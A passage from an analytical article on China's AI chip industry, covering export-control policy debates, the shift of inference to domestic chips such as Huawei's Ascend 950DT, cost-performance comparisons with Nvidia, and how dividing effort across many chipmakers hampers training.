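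The two sides draw opposite policy conclusions. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* recommends selling China capable but not top-level American chips to weaken its incentive to develop its own. McGuire replies that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically in any year until at least 2028. American chips would probably help Chinese developers immediately and, through lost sales, hurt companies like MetaX over a longer period.

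Graylin, who reported from the Shanghai conference, thinks the controls still slow down China's best developers. But he thinks tightening them further would achieve less, because those developers have already reorganised their work around the shortage.

### Why inference is moving to domestic chips first

Analysts agree more on the order in which Chinese developers will adopt domestic chips. In 2025, Blablová and Rahman noted that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Triolo expects Moonshot and Alibaba to start with inference, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and to move their main pretraining only after Huawei's new chips prove reliable or Nvidia's chips become too hard to get.

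The hardware explains much of this. Writing answers depends heavily on memory bandwidth, where Chinese chips are closest to Nvidia's. Cunningham compares Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's GB300:

| Measure | GB300 advantage over the 950DT |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 times |
| Arithmetic and inference speed | 3 to 5 times |
| Training speed on large clusters | 8 to 10 times |

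A lower price can make up for Chinese chips' weaker performance in inference. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. The B300 has twice the bandwidth, so the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. Nvidia's better software probably widens its advantage in practice.

LongCat-2.0 is the main counterexample, because Meituan used domestic chips for pretraining too. Liang was also cautiously optimistic about training on Huawei's chips, according to ChinaTalk. If US rules cut off access to Nvidia chips abroad, other developers may have to train on domestic chips before those chips are competitive. For now, MetaX's port follows the usual order of inference before training, since inference is the easier market for MetaX to enter.

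### Strength or divided effort?

Five Chinese chipmakers supported MiMo-V2.5-Pro on release day. None of them was among the four that TrendForce named as supporting DeepSeek V4 that week, so at least nine Chinese companies could quickly adapt a major new model to their chips. An operator has alternatives if one supplier runs out of chips or loses access to its foundry, and can use competing offers to negotiate a lower price.

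Each of the five companies had to develop its own kernels, compiler and driver. They compete for the same engineers, factory capacity and HBM, and none has nearly as many users as Nvidia to find bugs.

This division is manageable for inference. Each copy of MiMo-V2.5-Pro runs separately on one or a few servers, so a cloud company can send some requests to MetaX's chips and others to Enflame's. The company has to maintain two sets of software, but the chips never need to work together.

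The division is a much bigger problem for training. Cunningham estimates that Cambricon shipped 142,000 AI chips in 2025 and reports that Iluvatar CoreX had delivered about 52,000 by mid-2025. Adding the 55,000 that MetaX had sold by the end of 2025 gives about 250,000 chips, five times as many as Meituan used for LongCat-2.0. Even if one developer owned them all, it could not simply combine them for a single training run, because they use different software, links and number formats. It could use the largest uniform cluster for the main run and the smaller groups for experiments and inference.

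To reduce the duplication, Huawei, Biren, Enflame, Moore Threads and other Chinese companies have formed the Model-Chip Ecosystem Innovation Alliance to agree on common interfaces and model formats. According to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*, they are unlikely to unify their low-level software because their chips are too different, but they could agree on a layer above it. Developers could then write a program once and run it on any member's chips. Triton already works in roughly this way for individual kernels.
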